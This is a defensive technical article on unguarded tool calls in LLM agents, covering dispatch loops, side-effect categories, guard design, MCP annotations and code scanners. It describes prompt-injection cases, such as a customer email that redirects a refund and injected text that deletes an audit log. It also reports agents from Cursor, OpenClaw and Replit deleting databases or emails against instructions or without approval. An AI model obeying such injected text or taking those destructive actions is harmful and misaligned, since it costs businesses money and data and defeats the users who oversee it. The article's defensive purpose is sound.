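# Unguarded tool calls in LLM agents: why payments, emails and other actions often lack checks, and how to find them in source code

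## How a model's tool call becomes an action

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses actions and ordinary code carries them out. The model itself only produces text, so a developer writes functions that the model can request, such as one that looks up an order or one that sends an email. These functions are called tools. A tool call is a request to run a tool, made up of the tool's name and values for its arguments. Some tools only read data. Others have side effects, which are changes to something outside the agent's own working memory, such as a money transfer, a sent message or an updated record.

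Some code always runs between the model's request and the side effect, and that code may or may not be able to block the request. If it can't, the program issues a refund or sends an email on the model's request alone. Developers of code scanners call this an unguarded tool call. The check is missing from the program around the model, so a developer can look for the problem before anyone uses the agent.

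### One cycle

The developer first registers each tool with a name, a plain-language description, and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the arguments and their types. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide explains that these definitions go into the system message, the instructions a model receives before the conversation. Anthropic's *How tool use works* points out that the model receives the schema and, later, the function's result, but never its code. A rule in the tool's description, such as "never refund more than the customer paid", is therefore only advice to the model. Checking the refund amount in the function's code enforces the rule whatever the model outputs.

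When a user sends a message, the application passes it to the model along with the tool definitions. The model returns either plain text or structured output that requests one or more tool calls. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes the company's format, in which each request has an identifier, the tool's name and an object containing the argument values. OpenAI's format uses different labels but is otherwise nearly the same.

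A dispatcher, the ordinary code that receives a tool call, looks up the tool's name in its table of functions, usually checks that the arguments have the right shape, and runs the function. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes this component as a regular, deterministic program and stresses that the LLM never calls a tool directly. After the function runs, the dispatcher appends the result to the conversation and the model runs again. This loop repeats until the model returns a response with no tool calls.

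As an exception, Anthropic runs the code for a few tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the application usually sees the call only after it has finished. But most traffic, according to Anthropic, consists of tools that developers define and run themselves, and tools that issue refunds belong to this group.

### A shop's support agent

For example, a shop might use an agent with three tools to answer customers' emails. `mailer` and `payments` stand for the libraries that connect to the email and payment services, and `check_shape` compares the arguments with the tool's schema.

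```python
ORDERS = {"1001": {"customer": "ana@example.com", "paid": 40.00}}

def lookup_order(order_id):
    return ORDERS[order_id]
def send_email(to, body):
    return mailer.send(to, body)
def issue_refund(order_id, amount, destination):
    return payments.refund(order_id, amount, destination)  # <-- money moves here

TOOLS = {f.__name__: f for f in (lookup_order, send_email, issue_refund)}
def dispatch(call):
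    tool = TOOLS[call["name"]]              # does the tool exist?
    check_shape(tool, call["arguments"])    # right fields, right types?
    return tool(**call["arguments"])        # run it
```

The customer paid 40 dollars for order 1001. She writes that the lamp arrived broken and that she would like her money back. The model's first output requests `lookup_order` with the order number, and the dispatcher sends back the record, including the 40 dollars. The model's next output is this:

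```json
{
  "id": "call_02",
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {"order_id": "1001", "amount": 40.00, "destination": "original_card"}
}
```

No money has moved yet. The dispatcher finds `issue_refund` in its table, confirms that the amount is a number and the other two values are text, and runs the function. At the marked line, the payment service sends 40 dollars to the customer's card. The result goes back to the model, which then requests `send_email` to confirm the refund. After one more round, the model finishes with a line of text.

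If the amount in that call were 4000 and the destination were `acct_9931`, `check_shape` would still accept them, because they are still a number and a piece of text, and `payments.refund` would run with them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) makes the general point that a schema can reject malformed arguments but can't establish whether the agent may pay a well-formed account number. A developer could write a fixed ceiling into the schema, but the right ceiling for this call is the 40 dollars in the shop's order records, which a schema written last month doesn't contain. OpenAI's strict mode makes the model's arguments adhere reliably to the schema, which helps with missing fields and wrong types but would still let the 4,000-dollar refund through.

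The model controls all three arguments only because the developer left them for it to fill in. OpenAI's guide advises against asking the model for anything the application already knows. If the customer has picked her order from a menu, for example, code can pass the order number to the refund function. By the same reasoning, the shop's code would supply the destination too.

The example is close to published teaching code. OpenAI's *Orchestrating Agents* builds a customer service agent with two functions, `look_up_item` and `execute_refund`, and gives it written instructions to suggest a fix or provide a refund. The dispatcher in OpenAI's function-calling guide has a branch for `send_email` that takes the recipient and text from the model's arguments and sends the message. It raises an error for an unknown function name but does not check who the recipient is. The omission is understandable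 because sample code is deliberately short, but people start from this code when they build their own agents.

### The same function behind a form

Shops had refund functions long before they had agents. In a web application, an employee typically logs in, opens a refund page that her support role lets her access, fills in a form that already shows the order, and confirms a refund of 40 dollars to the original card on a final page before the function runs. She can still make a mistake, but she would have to miss it on several screens, and she would probably notice the figure 4,000 next to a 40-dollar order.

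In the agent, the model chooses the function, the arguments and the number of calls. Anthropic tells engineers they can integrate tool use like any other typed interface, with the difference that the caller is a language model choosing functions based on the conversation. That difference hardly matters for a weather lookup, but for `issue_refund` it removes the person whose judgement the screens relied on.

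Which of the old protections still apply depends on where the shop's programmers put them. If the server code that handles refunds checks the amount against the order, and the agent's tool goes through that code, the check still applies. The agent skips the confirmation page and any limit that only the form enforces. `issue_refund` as written above calls the payment library directly, so it bypasses all of these checks. The agent also acts with the application's payment key, which may well work for every order in the shop, whereas an employee acts under her own login, with any limits the shop has set for her.

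A single model response can contain several tool calls, and OpenAI recommends that developers write their code to assume it will. A setting limits the model to one call per response, but the model can still make another call the next time the loop runs.

### How a wrong call arises

A model can cause a wrong refund by misunderstanding the customer, for example by requesting the full 40 dollars when the customer wants 8 dollars back for one item. It can also request the same refund twice if the payment service pays out but replies too late, because the model receives an error and tries again. A third cause is prompt injection, in which a model treats text in an email, web page or document as instructions.

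Misunderstandings and repeated calls can both happen without an attacker. OpenAI warns in its guide that an older model, the April 2025 snapshot of GPT-4.1 nano, sometimes returns several calls to the same tool in one response, and it advises developers to turn off parallel calls for that model. If the tool were `issue_refund`, two identical calls to refund a 40-dollar order would request 80 dollars in total.

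Prompt injection involves an attacker, but the attacker doesn't need access to the code. The model receives the developer's instructions, the customer's message and the results of earlier tool calls together as text, and anyone who can write part of that text can try to steer the output. Mellafe Zuvic lists retrieved documents, web pages, email bodies, support tickets, product descriptions and earlier tool outputs as places where an attacker can put such text. For example, a customer of the shop could write, below a complaint about a lamp, that the accounts department now pays refunds to `acct_9931` and that order 1001 qualifies for 4,000 dollars. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback, some of which contains injected text, and the model outputs a database query with an added command that deletes the table holding the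 audit log.

How often such text works varies widely between models. Mellafe Zuvic reports a sandboxed test of 27 models in which the injected text presented the forbidden action as a step that the user's task required. The 12 cheaper models, the sort a company might pick for high-volume traffic, attempted the unauthorised action at an average rate of 60 per cent. The average for the 15 flagship models was 19 per cent, and one of them, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, never attempted it. These averages come from one researcher's benchmark, without confidence intervals, and they count attempts in a sandbox, so the exact figures may not carry over to a real shop. They are still evidence against a design in which the model alone decides where a refund goes.

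### MCP and static analysis

In the example, all the code sits in one program. Many agents instead get tools from elsewhere through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to servers that offer tools. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it in November 2024 as a single replacement for the custom connections that developers had been writing for each data source. The agent's program sends a `tools/list` request to fetch the tool definitions and a `tools/call` request to run a tool with given arguments. Model Context Protocol (2026), the maintainers' announcement of the July 2026 version, reports close to half a billion downloads of the main development kits a month. The specification's page on tools, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), requires servers to validate inputs and implement access controls. It only recommends that a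 human be able to deny a call, and it leaves the form of user interaction to whoever builds the application. If the shop used a refund tool on a payment company's MCP server, the line that moves the money would be in code that the shop may be unable to read, and any check on the amount might be there too.

Static analysis means examining a program's code without running it. Compilers do this to warn about unused variables, and security scanners do it to find dangerous operations. Adam and colleagues explain that the analysis covers every possible execution of the code, gives the same result each time, and can find each place where a tool calls a library function that writes a file or opens a network connection. However, it has to work without the values that appear only at run time. In their example, a tool writes to a file path supplied in the tool call. An analyser can establish that the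 tool writes files, but the path could be anything, so it cannot distinguish a harmless write in the project folder from one that overwrites the user's settings. In the shop example, a scanner can establish that `issue_refund` reaches `payments.refund` and that no line in between compares the amount with the order. It cannot determine whether a model will ever request 4,000 dollars, or whether the payment service would reject a refund larger than the original charge.

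### A provisional definition

The open-source scanner *diplomat-agent* looks for "unguarded tool calls with real-world side effects", according to its project page. Its sample output flags a function, `process_refund`, that calls the payment service Stripe with no write protection and no rate limit. Another open-source scanner, *kiff-scan*, looks for paths from a model-controlled parameter to an action such as a deletion or a payment, and reports whether anything on the path can block the action.

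The second wording is more useful because it concerns whether code can refuse an action, not just whether a check exists. A guard is code that runs before a side effect and can stop it. A tool call is unguarded if a model's output can cause a side effect through some code path with no effective guard. The word "effective" is needed because the shop's dispatcher does contain two checks. It rejects a call to a tool that doesn't exist and a call whose amount is a word, but it can't stop a well-formed refund of 4,000 dollars to a stranger's account. By this definition, `issue_refund` is unguarded from the day the developer registers it, even if every refund the model requests is correct.

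## Which actions count as side effects, and what makes them dangerous

Issuing a refund has a side effect and looking up an order doesn't, but some tools are harder to classify, such as one that saves a draft or one that searches the web with a customer's name in the query.

A tool call has a side effect if it changes anything outside the agent's working memory, which consists of the conversation so far and the variables the program holds while it runs. The change would remain even if the program crashed just after the call and lost everything it held. For example, `issue_refund` leaves the customer with 40 dollars more. `lookup_order` doesn't change the order, although it uses some processor time on the database server and may add a line to the server's log. Those traces are side effects under a literal reading of the definition, but in practice people ignore them. Model Context Protocol's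 *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for the protocol's C# library, describes read-only tools as having no side effects "beyond computational resource usage".

Adam and colleagues define side effects more broadly, as all of a tool's interactions with the real world, including reading a file. Reading a secret changes nothing, but a later network call can leak it, so their analysis has to find both steps. The narrower definition is enough for finding missing checks, because a guard on the network call can stop the leak.

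### Payments

One line of Python can charge a customer through the payment company Stripe, for example `stripe.Charge.create(amount=4000, currency="usd", customer=customer_id)`. The amount is in cents, so this line charges 40 dollars, and if a model mixes up cents and dollars, the charge is wrong by a factor of 100. The model can also pick the wrong customer or, in a refund, the wrong destination.

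The shop can undo a payment on its own only if it received the money. It can refund the difference to a customer it overcharged, but to recover 4,000 dollars it refunded to `acct_9931`, it needs help from the bank or the account's owner.

Some payments are wrong only because of their timing. The project page of the scanner *kiff-scan* gives the example of a refund issued twice before the first one settles. Both calls can have the right customer, amount and card, and the agent may have permission to make each one. The scanner sorts consequences into eight categories and marks seven as dependent on the system's current state. Its developers warn that actions in those seven need an authorization check, but that the check alone is not enough.

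Repetition also defeats a limit on the size of each payment. Guarnelli, the developer of *diplomat-agent*, warns in the post *We Scanned 16 AI Agent Repos* of a model that calls `refund()` 200 times in a loop. Suppose the shop limits each refund to 500 dollars but not the number of refunds. Every call passes the check, and the loop can pay out 200 × 500 = 100,000 dollars. At five seconds a call, that would take less than 17 minutes. An attacker who wanted the 4,000 dollars from the earlier example would need eight calls.

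The 100,000 dollars is the most that the shop's code allows in 200 calls. The actual loss could be much smaller, because the model might stop early, the payment service might reject a refund, or the account might run out of money. Limiting each refund to the price of the order instead of a fixed amount lowers the maximum loss but still allows repeated refunds. If the code compares each refund with the 40 dollars the customer paid without subtracting earlier refunds, 200 refunds on order 1001 still come to 8,000 dollars.

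### Emails and messages

Python code typically sends an email with `smtp.sendmail(sender, recipient, text)` and a Slack message with `slack_client.chat_postMessage(channel=channel, text=text)`. Support agents routinely send messages, so the danger comes almost entirely from a wrong recipient or wrong text. The agent could send one customer's order history to another customer, or promise a refund that the shop doesn't owe.

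The shop can't recall an email once the recipient's server has accepted it. It can send a correction, but the recipient keeps the original. People can delete Slack messages, but colleagues may already have read them. The harm often falls on someone outside the exchange, such as the customer whose address and purchases were in the email. Sending 200 copies to one person is mostly a nuisance, but sending that customer's details to 200 strangers is much worse than sending them to one.

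### Shell commands

A shell is a program that runs typed commands. A tool can pass it a command with `subprocess.run(command, shell=True)` in Python or `execSync(command)` in JavaScript. The argument is a small program, so the same line of the tool's code can list the files in a folder (`ls`) or delete a folder and everything in it (`rm -rf`).

A shell tool can therefore cause most of the other side effects. If the shop's payment key is on the machine, a command can call the payment service directly and bypass every check in `issue_refund`. Whether anyone can undo a command depends on what it did. Guarnelli treats shell commands and other code execution as a separate class of risk, and advises developers to generally remove them rather than guard them. That advice makes sense for a support agent, which doesn't need a shell, but a coding agent would be much less useful without one.

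### Database writes and deletions

With SQLAlchemy, a common Python library for databases, `session.add(row)` adds a record and `session.delete(row)` marks one for deletion. Neither change is permanent until `session.commit()` runs, and until then `session.rollback()` can cancel both. A tool that commits within the same function makes the change permanent long before a person could notice a mistake. After that, recovery depends on whether a copy exists elsewhere.

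Overwriting data can destroy as much as deleting it. If the agent overwrites a customer's address, the old one is lost unless the database keeps a history. Guarnelli describes a function in Khoj, an open-source AI assistant, that lets the model delete and replace what the assistant has stored about a user, with no confirmation, rate limit or validation of the new content.

A single deletion can also do a lot of damage without a loop. `DELETE FROM orders WHERE id = 1001` removes one order, while `DELETE FROM orders` removes all of them. Running either command again usually changes nothing more.

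### Three deletions in 2025 and 2026

On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single API call removed both the database and the backups stored with it. The outage lasted 30 hours. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports the founder's complaint that the hosting company, Railway, required no confirmation for such a call.

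Abdelwahab confirms on Railway's own blog that the check was missing. The agent found a long-lived access token on disk and used it to call Railway's API, which was designed for automated scripts. The API ran the deletion immediately, with no way to undo it, while customers who deleted the same thing through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to change their minds. Railway has since recovered the data and given the API the same 48-hour delay.

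In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox, but on her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails. She wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (Çıtak, 2026) attributes the failure to compaction, in which an agent shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more and can lose instructions. This explanation may be incomplete, since Yue said there was a part she hadn't figured out. Whatever the cause, her requirement for approval was a sentence in the model's input, and it didn't prevent the deletions.

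Fortune (2025) reports a similar failure from July 2025, based on posts by the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. He was testing the coding agent of Replit, a development platform, under a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent changes to live systems. The agent still wiped a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The freeze evidently didn't block the agent's access to the database.

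### Comparing the actions

The table compares the actions from the point of view of a business that runs an agent.

| Action | Can the business undo it? | Who bears the harm? | Does repetition multiply the harm? | Where is the danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging a card | Usually, with a refund | The customer | Yes | Amount, customer, timing |
| Refunding money | Only with help from the bank or recipient | The business | Yes | Amount, destination, timing |
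| Sending an email or message | Rarely; it can send a correction | The recipient, or the person the text is about | Yes, especially with new recipients | Recipient and text |
| Running a shell command | Depends on the command | Anyone whose data the machine can reach | Depends on the command | The command, and having a shell at all |
| Writing to a database | If a history or backup exists | The business and the people in the records | Yes for new records, no for the same value again | The record and the new value |
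| Deleting from a database | From a separate backup, or during a delay | The business and the people in the records | Only across different records | The act itself, and how much it covers |

Some tool calls are dangerous only with certain arguments, which code can check against data the business already has, such as the price of an order. Other calls are unacceptable with any arguments, and the simplest protection is not to give the agent those tools. A support agent, for example, has no good reason to delete the order database.

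### Hard cases

Saving a draft email in the shop's mailbox is a side effect, because the draft would still be there after a crash. The effect is mild because an employee can delete the draft and nobody outside the shop has read it. A draft that exists only in the conversation isn't a side effect. Saving a draft amounts to sending it if another program automatically sends whatever is in the drafts folder.

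Web requests are harder to classify from the code. By convention, programs use a GET request to fetch something and a POST, PUT or PATCH request to change something, but a server's programmers can ignore the convention. If a GET request to `/orders/1001/cancel` cancels the order, it has a side effect, but it falls outside the POST, PUT and PATCH requests that *diplomat-agent* counts as writes. Those writes can also include requests that change nothing, because some search services accept long queries by POST.

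A search can also leak data. Suppose the support agent searches the web for "ana@example.com broken lamp order 1001". The search company now has the customer's email address and order number, and would still have them after a crash, so the search is a side effect by the definition, even though it changes no web page. Searching the shop's own records for the same words isn't a side effect, because nobody new learns anything.

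Such a leak becomes an attack when someone plants instructions telling the model what to put in the query. In a post on tool labels, Model Context Protocol (2026) discusses what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read something private and send it to an attacker. Researchers have demonstrated this with a malicious calendar event, a server that reads calendars and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. The protocol's maintainers conclude that the risk of a tool such as `search_emails` depends on which other tools the agent has. The protocol's specification recommends showing users a tool's inputs before the call, which would let the shop's employee notice the customer's address in the query.

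On the stricter reading, a tool's call to a second model, for example to translate a reply, is also a side effect, because the provider bills for it and the charge remains even if the program crashes. The call changes no record, so a looser reading could treat its cost as the "computational resource usage" that the C# reference page excludes. The harm comes mainly from repetition. At one cent per call, a loop of 100,000 calls costs 1,000 dollars.

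Some products are built to run shell commands. In *What I found scanning 3 AI agent codebases for unguarded tool calls*, Guarnelli concedes that flagging every shell command in such a product is "technically correct and contextually obvious", and he recommends reviewing the findings rather than treating each one as a fault. Running a command is still a side effect, though, and the product's purpose doesn't show that the user wanted that particular command, which may have come from a web page the agent read.

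### A scanner's catalogue

A scanner needs these distinctions in a form that it can match against code. Guarnelli's scanner for the TypeScript language, *diplomat-agent-ts*, has more than 40 patterns in 12 categories:

- `payment`, for money
- `database_write`, `database_delete` and `file_delete`, for stored data
- `http_write`, `email`, `messaging` and `publish`, for things that leave the program
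- `dynamic_code` and `destructive`, for running code or other programs
- `llm_call` and `agent_invocation`, for calls to a model or another agent

The `destructive` category covers code that starts another program or a shell, even if the command only lists files. Deleting a database record falls under `database_delete` instead. One call can fall into several categories. The list isn't ordered by severity, and a one-cent model call gets its own category just as a card payment does.

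A scanner can't always identify a side effect from the function name alone. `client.messages.create()` sends a text message if `client` comes from the telephone service Twilio, but requests text from a model if it comes from Anthropic. For ambiguous names like this one, *diplomat-agent-ts* also checks which packages the file imports.

A catalogue also omits any action its developer didn't anticipate. This one has a category for deleting a file but none for overwriting one, which can destroy the same contents. If the shop wraps Stripe in its own `payments` library, a scanner that only recognises Stripe's function names may miss the call in `issue_refund` unless it also examines the library.

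### The tool's own declaration

In MCP, the developer of a tool can describe its effects directly with four optional labels, which the protocol calls annotations or hints. Labels left blank take cautious defaults. The labels cover the following questions.

| Hint | Question | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Can it overwrite or delete, rather than only add? | Yes |
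| `idempotentHint` | Does repeating the same call have no additional effect? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Can it interact with an open-ended set of outside parties? | Yes |

An application can use these answers to decide when to ask the user. In an example from the protocol's maintainers, the application lists the files a tool would delete and waits for confirmation. It might run a read-only tool from a trusted server without asking.

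The four hints omit much of what makes an action dangerous, including the amount of money involved, who bears the harm and whether anyone can undo the call. Nuxt's documentation for its MCP toolkit labels a deletion tool both destructive and idempotent, since deleting a record twice has the same result as deleting it once. That is correct, but the first call can still delete a record that someone needs.

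`issue_refund` shows a more serious gap. The C# page describes a tool as non-destructive if it makes only additive updates. A refund arguably just adds a payment to the records, and `send_email` just adds a message, so a developer could honestly mark both tools as non-destructive. An application that asks for confirmation only before destructive calls would then run both without asking. A developer could also honestly mark the web search that leaked a customer's address as read-only.

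Hints can also be false, since a server can label a tool read-only and still use it to delete the user's files. The specification therefore requires applications to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. During the original design discussion, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how an application could use a flag it can't trust. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and leave each application's developers to decide how much weight to give it. According to the maintainers, most applications trust any server the user has installed, so they give a careless developer's labels as much weight as a careful one's.

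The cautious defaults help only if applications and libraries keep them. The maintainers report that many servers ship without annotations and that applications vary in how strictly they follow the defaults. ToolUniverse, a tool library from a Harvard Medical School laboratory, reverses two of the defaults by labeling tools as read-only and non-destructive unless a developer specifies otherwise. Its code comments link the read-only default to database queries, where it makes sense. But if a developer added a tool that writes data and forgot to change the defaults, the tool would be mislabeled as safe.

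In March 2026, Model Context Protocol's maintainers listed five open proposals for new annotations or related features, including labels for secrets and untrusted output. The protocol's charter for the group studying them lists six. The July specification's list of changes includes none to the four existing hints (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The maintainers warn against relying on any such label for a guarantee. If a tool must never send data out, they recommend network controls or a sandbox (an environment that restricts what a program can reach).

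A catalogue and a declaration complement each other. A scanner doesn't depend on the tool developer's honesty, but it needs the code. If the tool runs on another company's server, the shop can still read its annotation but has to trust that the company made it accurate.

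## What counts as a guard

Knowing that `issue_refund` moves money doesn't tell a developer whether anything can stop a wrong refund. A guard is effective against a wrong call if it meets four conditions:

1. It runs on every path to the side effect.
2. It runs before the side effect.
3. If it refuses, the side effect doesn't happen.
4. It decides on facts that the model can't alter.

A guard can meet all four criteria for one wrong call and fail them for another. For example, a type check reliably blocks a refund if the amount is the word "forty" instead of a number, but it lets through a mistaken refund of $4,000 because 4,000 is a valid number.

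### Running on every path, at the right moment

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized. It applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as in normal use. They also distrusted designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the permission may have changed.

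If the shop's programmers add an amount check to the dispatcher, a nightly script that retries failed refunds by calling `issue_refund` directly would skip it. Moving the check into `issue_refund` covers the script, but not a shell tool that can access the payment key. Mellafe Zuvic suggests three places for a guard: inside the application, in a small proxy beside it, or in a gateway that handles all outgoing calls. He thinks the choice doesn't affect security as long as every call with a side effect passes through the guard. Developers who get their tools over MCP have to add the guard themselves. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* notes that the protocol has no built-in step that evaluates policy before a call runs.

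A check can also run too late to prevent the action it is meant to guard. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that loads a third-party add-on and runs its setup code before the permission check.

A subtler fault is a guard that runs too early. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads that a data snapshot has passed validation and may be used. Before the agent acts, the snapshot's version number changes, perhaps because of a routine audit that leaves the snapshot usable or a failed validation that doesn't. A guard that compares version numbers blocks the write in both cases, while one that looks up the validation result at the moment of the write blocks it only if validation has failed. The shop has a similar problem if one model response contains two 40-dollar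 refunds for order 1001 and the dispatcher checks both calls before running either, because neither check finds an earlier refund.

### Refusing and failing closed

A check isn't a guard if the code that calls it ignores its result. A system fails closed if it refuses the action when the check crashes, can't produce a result, or is missing. Saltzer and Schroeder gave a practical reason to prefer this: people quickly notice a mistake that wrongly refuses access, but a mistake that wrongly allows it can go unnoticed in normal use.

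An early version of ScopeGate, a guard that Mellafe Zuvic built for agents' tool calls, had a limit on amounts that mistakenly let through NaN ("not a number"), a special value for undefined results such as infinity minus infinity. The comparison NaN > 500 is false, so a rule that refuses amounts greater than 500 never refuses NaN. The current version requires the amount to be a finite number between zero and the ceiling, which excludes NaN.

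If a guard refuses the call on every error, a bug in the guard blocks correct calls. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a gate for customer-service agents that does the opposite in some of its checks. If the code that compares a call with the records crashes, the gate counts that as no violation. That may be reasonable for a seat change, but if the shop's refund check worked this way, a crash would let a refund of any amount through.

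### Facts the model can't alter

The last condition goes back to an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler there that had permission to write in its own directory because it kept usage statistics in it. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system confirmed that the compiler could write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

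The compiler had both its own permission and that of the user who ran it, with no way to specify which to use for a particular file, so Hardy called it a confused deputy. In the shop, `issue_refund` acts with the shop's payment key, but the destination may come from a customer's email by way of the model. If the code accepts the destination because the model supplied it, the customer is using the shop's authority. Mellafe Zuvic describes this design as one in which the model supplies both the action and the evidence that the action is authorised.

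Hardy also explains why the obvious fixes fail. Checking for the billing file's name wouldn't protect the other sensitive files in the directory, or those added later. Refusing all writes to the directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. The debugging code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone gave the compiler the extra permission. The shop's refund function can go wrong in the same way when a developer registers it as a tool, so that calls no longer have to come through an employee's form.

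The facts for a refund decision should therefore come from the order record, the customer's verified identity and limits the shop has set. Mellafe Zuvic goes further and requires that no part of the policy come from any model's output, even if the policy is written before the agent runs. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) breaks that rule by using an LLM to turn a written policy into checks. Once the agent is running, though, the gate takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, not from the model's claims about them.

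Tool results can contain an attacker's text, though. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) deals with this by accepting a value only from one field of one lookup, both named in advance. In its example, an agent may send Alice a report only at the address in a particular field of the company's directory. An address given for her anywhere else doesn't count, and if a second lookup returns a different address, the system blocks any more sends in that task. But if the directory is wrong, the report goes to the wrong person.

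No guard of this kind can establish that the lamp arrived broken. The model can't alter the customer's message, but the customer may have lied in it.

### Six kinds of guard

Most guards fall into six kinds, and each stops different wrong calls in the shop.

| Guard | Stops | Lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Argument validation | An amount of "forty", a negative amount, an amount above a fixed maximum | A plausible amount on the wrong order, or a stranger's account number in the right format |
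| Authorization | A refund on an order, or to an account, that this customer has no claim to | A 40-dollar refund to a customer who asked for 8 |
| Human confirmation | Any wrong call that the reviewer notices | Any wrong call that the reviewer approves |
| Rate and spending limits | The rest of a 200-refund loop, once the limit is reached | One wrong refund within the limit |
| Idempotency key | A second payout when a program resends the same request | A wrong first refund, or a repeat with a new key |
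| Sandbox | A shell command that tries to read the payment key | Misuse of any service that the sandbox has to allow |

An authorization check can allow harmful actions and block legitimate ones if its rule is a poor fit. Yu and colleagues tested a rule that lets a banking agent pay only accounts that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history. Across 288 simulated attacks, the rule blocked every payment to the attacker's account. In eight of them, the agent still diverted money to an account already in the history, which the rule permits. The rule also blocked a legitimate bill payment because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill.

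Human confirmation is the guard most likely to catch a 40-dollar refund to a customer who asked for 8 dollars. The order record allows both amounts, and only the customer's message shows which is right. Long before LLM agents, Saltzer and Schroeder defined "prescript" in their glossary as a rule that creates an opportunity for human judgement before access.

The approval has to apply to the call that runs. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a system that ties each approval to a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the complete call, so that changing any argument cancels the approval. In *Agenra*, an approval also works only once, and the agent can't issue approvals. Neither system can check whether the reviewer judged correctly, and someone who approves many requests a day may stop reading them.

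Whoever sets a rate or spending limit must decide whether failed calls count toward it. If a refund request times out, the shop doesn't know whether the money has moved. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues count each attempt against the limit before the tool runs and never restore it, even if the call fails. Retries therefore can't exceed the limit, but a harmless network failure can use up the only attempt allowed for a legitimate task.

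Widening a permission can also block an action that the policy used to allow. Suppose an agent may delete two files, A and B, once each. The policy lists the permission for B before the one for A, and the system uses the first permission that fits. A developer then widens B's permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses up the widened permission. The remaining permission covers only A, so the agent can't delete B but can delete A again, which the developer meant to forbid.

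An idempotency key prevents a second payment when the program resends a request after a time-out, provided that the payment service supports such keys. The service recognises the repeated key and pays only once. If the dispatcher generates a random key for every tool call, the model's second request carries a new key and the service pays again. If the shop builds the key from the order number and the amount, two legitimate 8-dollar refunds for two items in the same order get the same key, and the customer receives only one. A key based on the number of the customer's return request avoids both problems, provided that the shop's code supplies it.

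A sandbox is useful for shell commands, because nobody can list every harmful command in advance. But Zhang and colleagues warn that it doesn't help if the dispatcher finds and runs the tool outside the sandbox. A sandbox does little to guard refunds, because a support agent needs access to the payment service to do its job.

### Capability gating and per-call authorization

Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes capability gating, which sets in advance which tools an agent has, from per-call authorization, which determines whether a particular call, with its argument values, may run now. Developers often confuse the two. His audit of popular agent frameworks found capability gating by default but no per-call authorization that fails closed.

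Capability gating is enough for tools that the support agent doesn't need, such as a shell. The shop can't withhold `issue_refund`, because issuing refunds is part of the agent's job. Once the agent has the tool, capability gating doesn't stop it from refunding 4,000 dollars instead of 40.

*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks constraints on a model's output by how firmly the program enforces them. A prompt-only constraint is a request to the model, so it fails whenever the model errs or follows injected text. A code-checked constraint fails only if the check has a bug. A capability-bound constraint can't fail, because the program lacks the means to violate it. This ranking is a reason to remove choices from the model where possible and check only those that remain.

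It's possible to remove a choice without removing a whole tool. Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy was a capability in a narrower sense, an unforgeable ticket that identifies one object and grants access to it. The compiler would have held a ticket for its statistics file, and the user would have given the compiler another for the debugging file. A user without access to the billing file would have had no ticket for that file to pass on.

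The shop can get a similar effect in ordinary code by filling in the order number and destination itself and letting the model choose only the amount. An email that mentions `acct_9931` then can't redirect the refund, because the model can't set the destination account.

*ToolFence* (2026) describes a less drastic version, in which the model still fills in every argument. Before the agent reads any untrusted text, the system decides which values it will accept. It can fix an argument's value, require it to match a particular field from a trusted lookup, or leave it free if it doesn't affect what the call is authorised to do. A monitor checks every value against these rules just before the call runs. In the shop, the wording of an email could be free, but the recipient would have to match the address in the order record.

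### ScopeGate on the shop's refunds

ScopeGate sits between the model and the tools. It receives the proposed call, some trusted context from the application and a policy written by the people who run the agent. No LLM takes part in the decision. A simplified policy for the shop could look like this:

```python
POLICY = {
    "lookup_order": {},
    "send_email": {},
    "issue_refund": {
        "allowed_args": {"destination": {"original_card"}},
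        "amount_field": "amount",
        "ceiling": 500,
        "needs_idempotency_key": True,
    },
}
```

Suppose an injected instruction leads the model to request a 4,000-dollar refund on order 1001 to `acct_9931`. ScopeGate has five stages:

1. Scope: the tool has to be in the policy. `issue_refund` is there, so the check continues. A call to a tool that the policy doesn't list would end here.
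2. Authorization: each restricted argument has to be on its list of allowed values. `acct_9931` isn't on the list of destinations, so ScopeGate refuses the call and the later stages don't run.
3. Money ceiling: the amount has to be a finite number from zero to 500. If the model had requested 4,000 dollars to the original card, the call would have ended at this stage.
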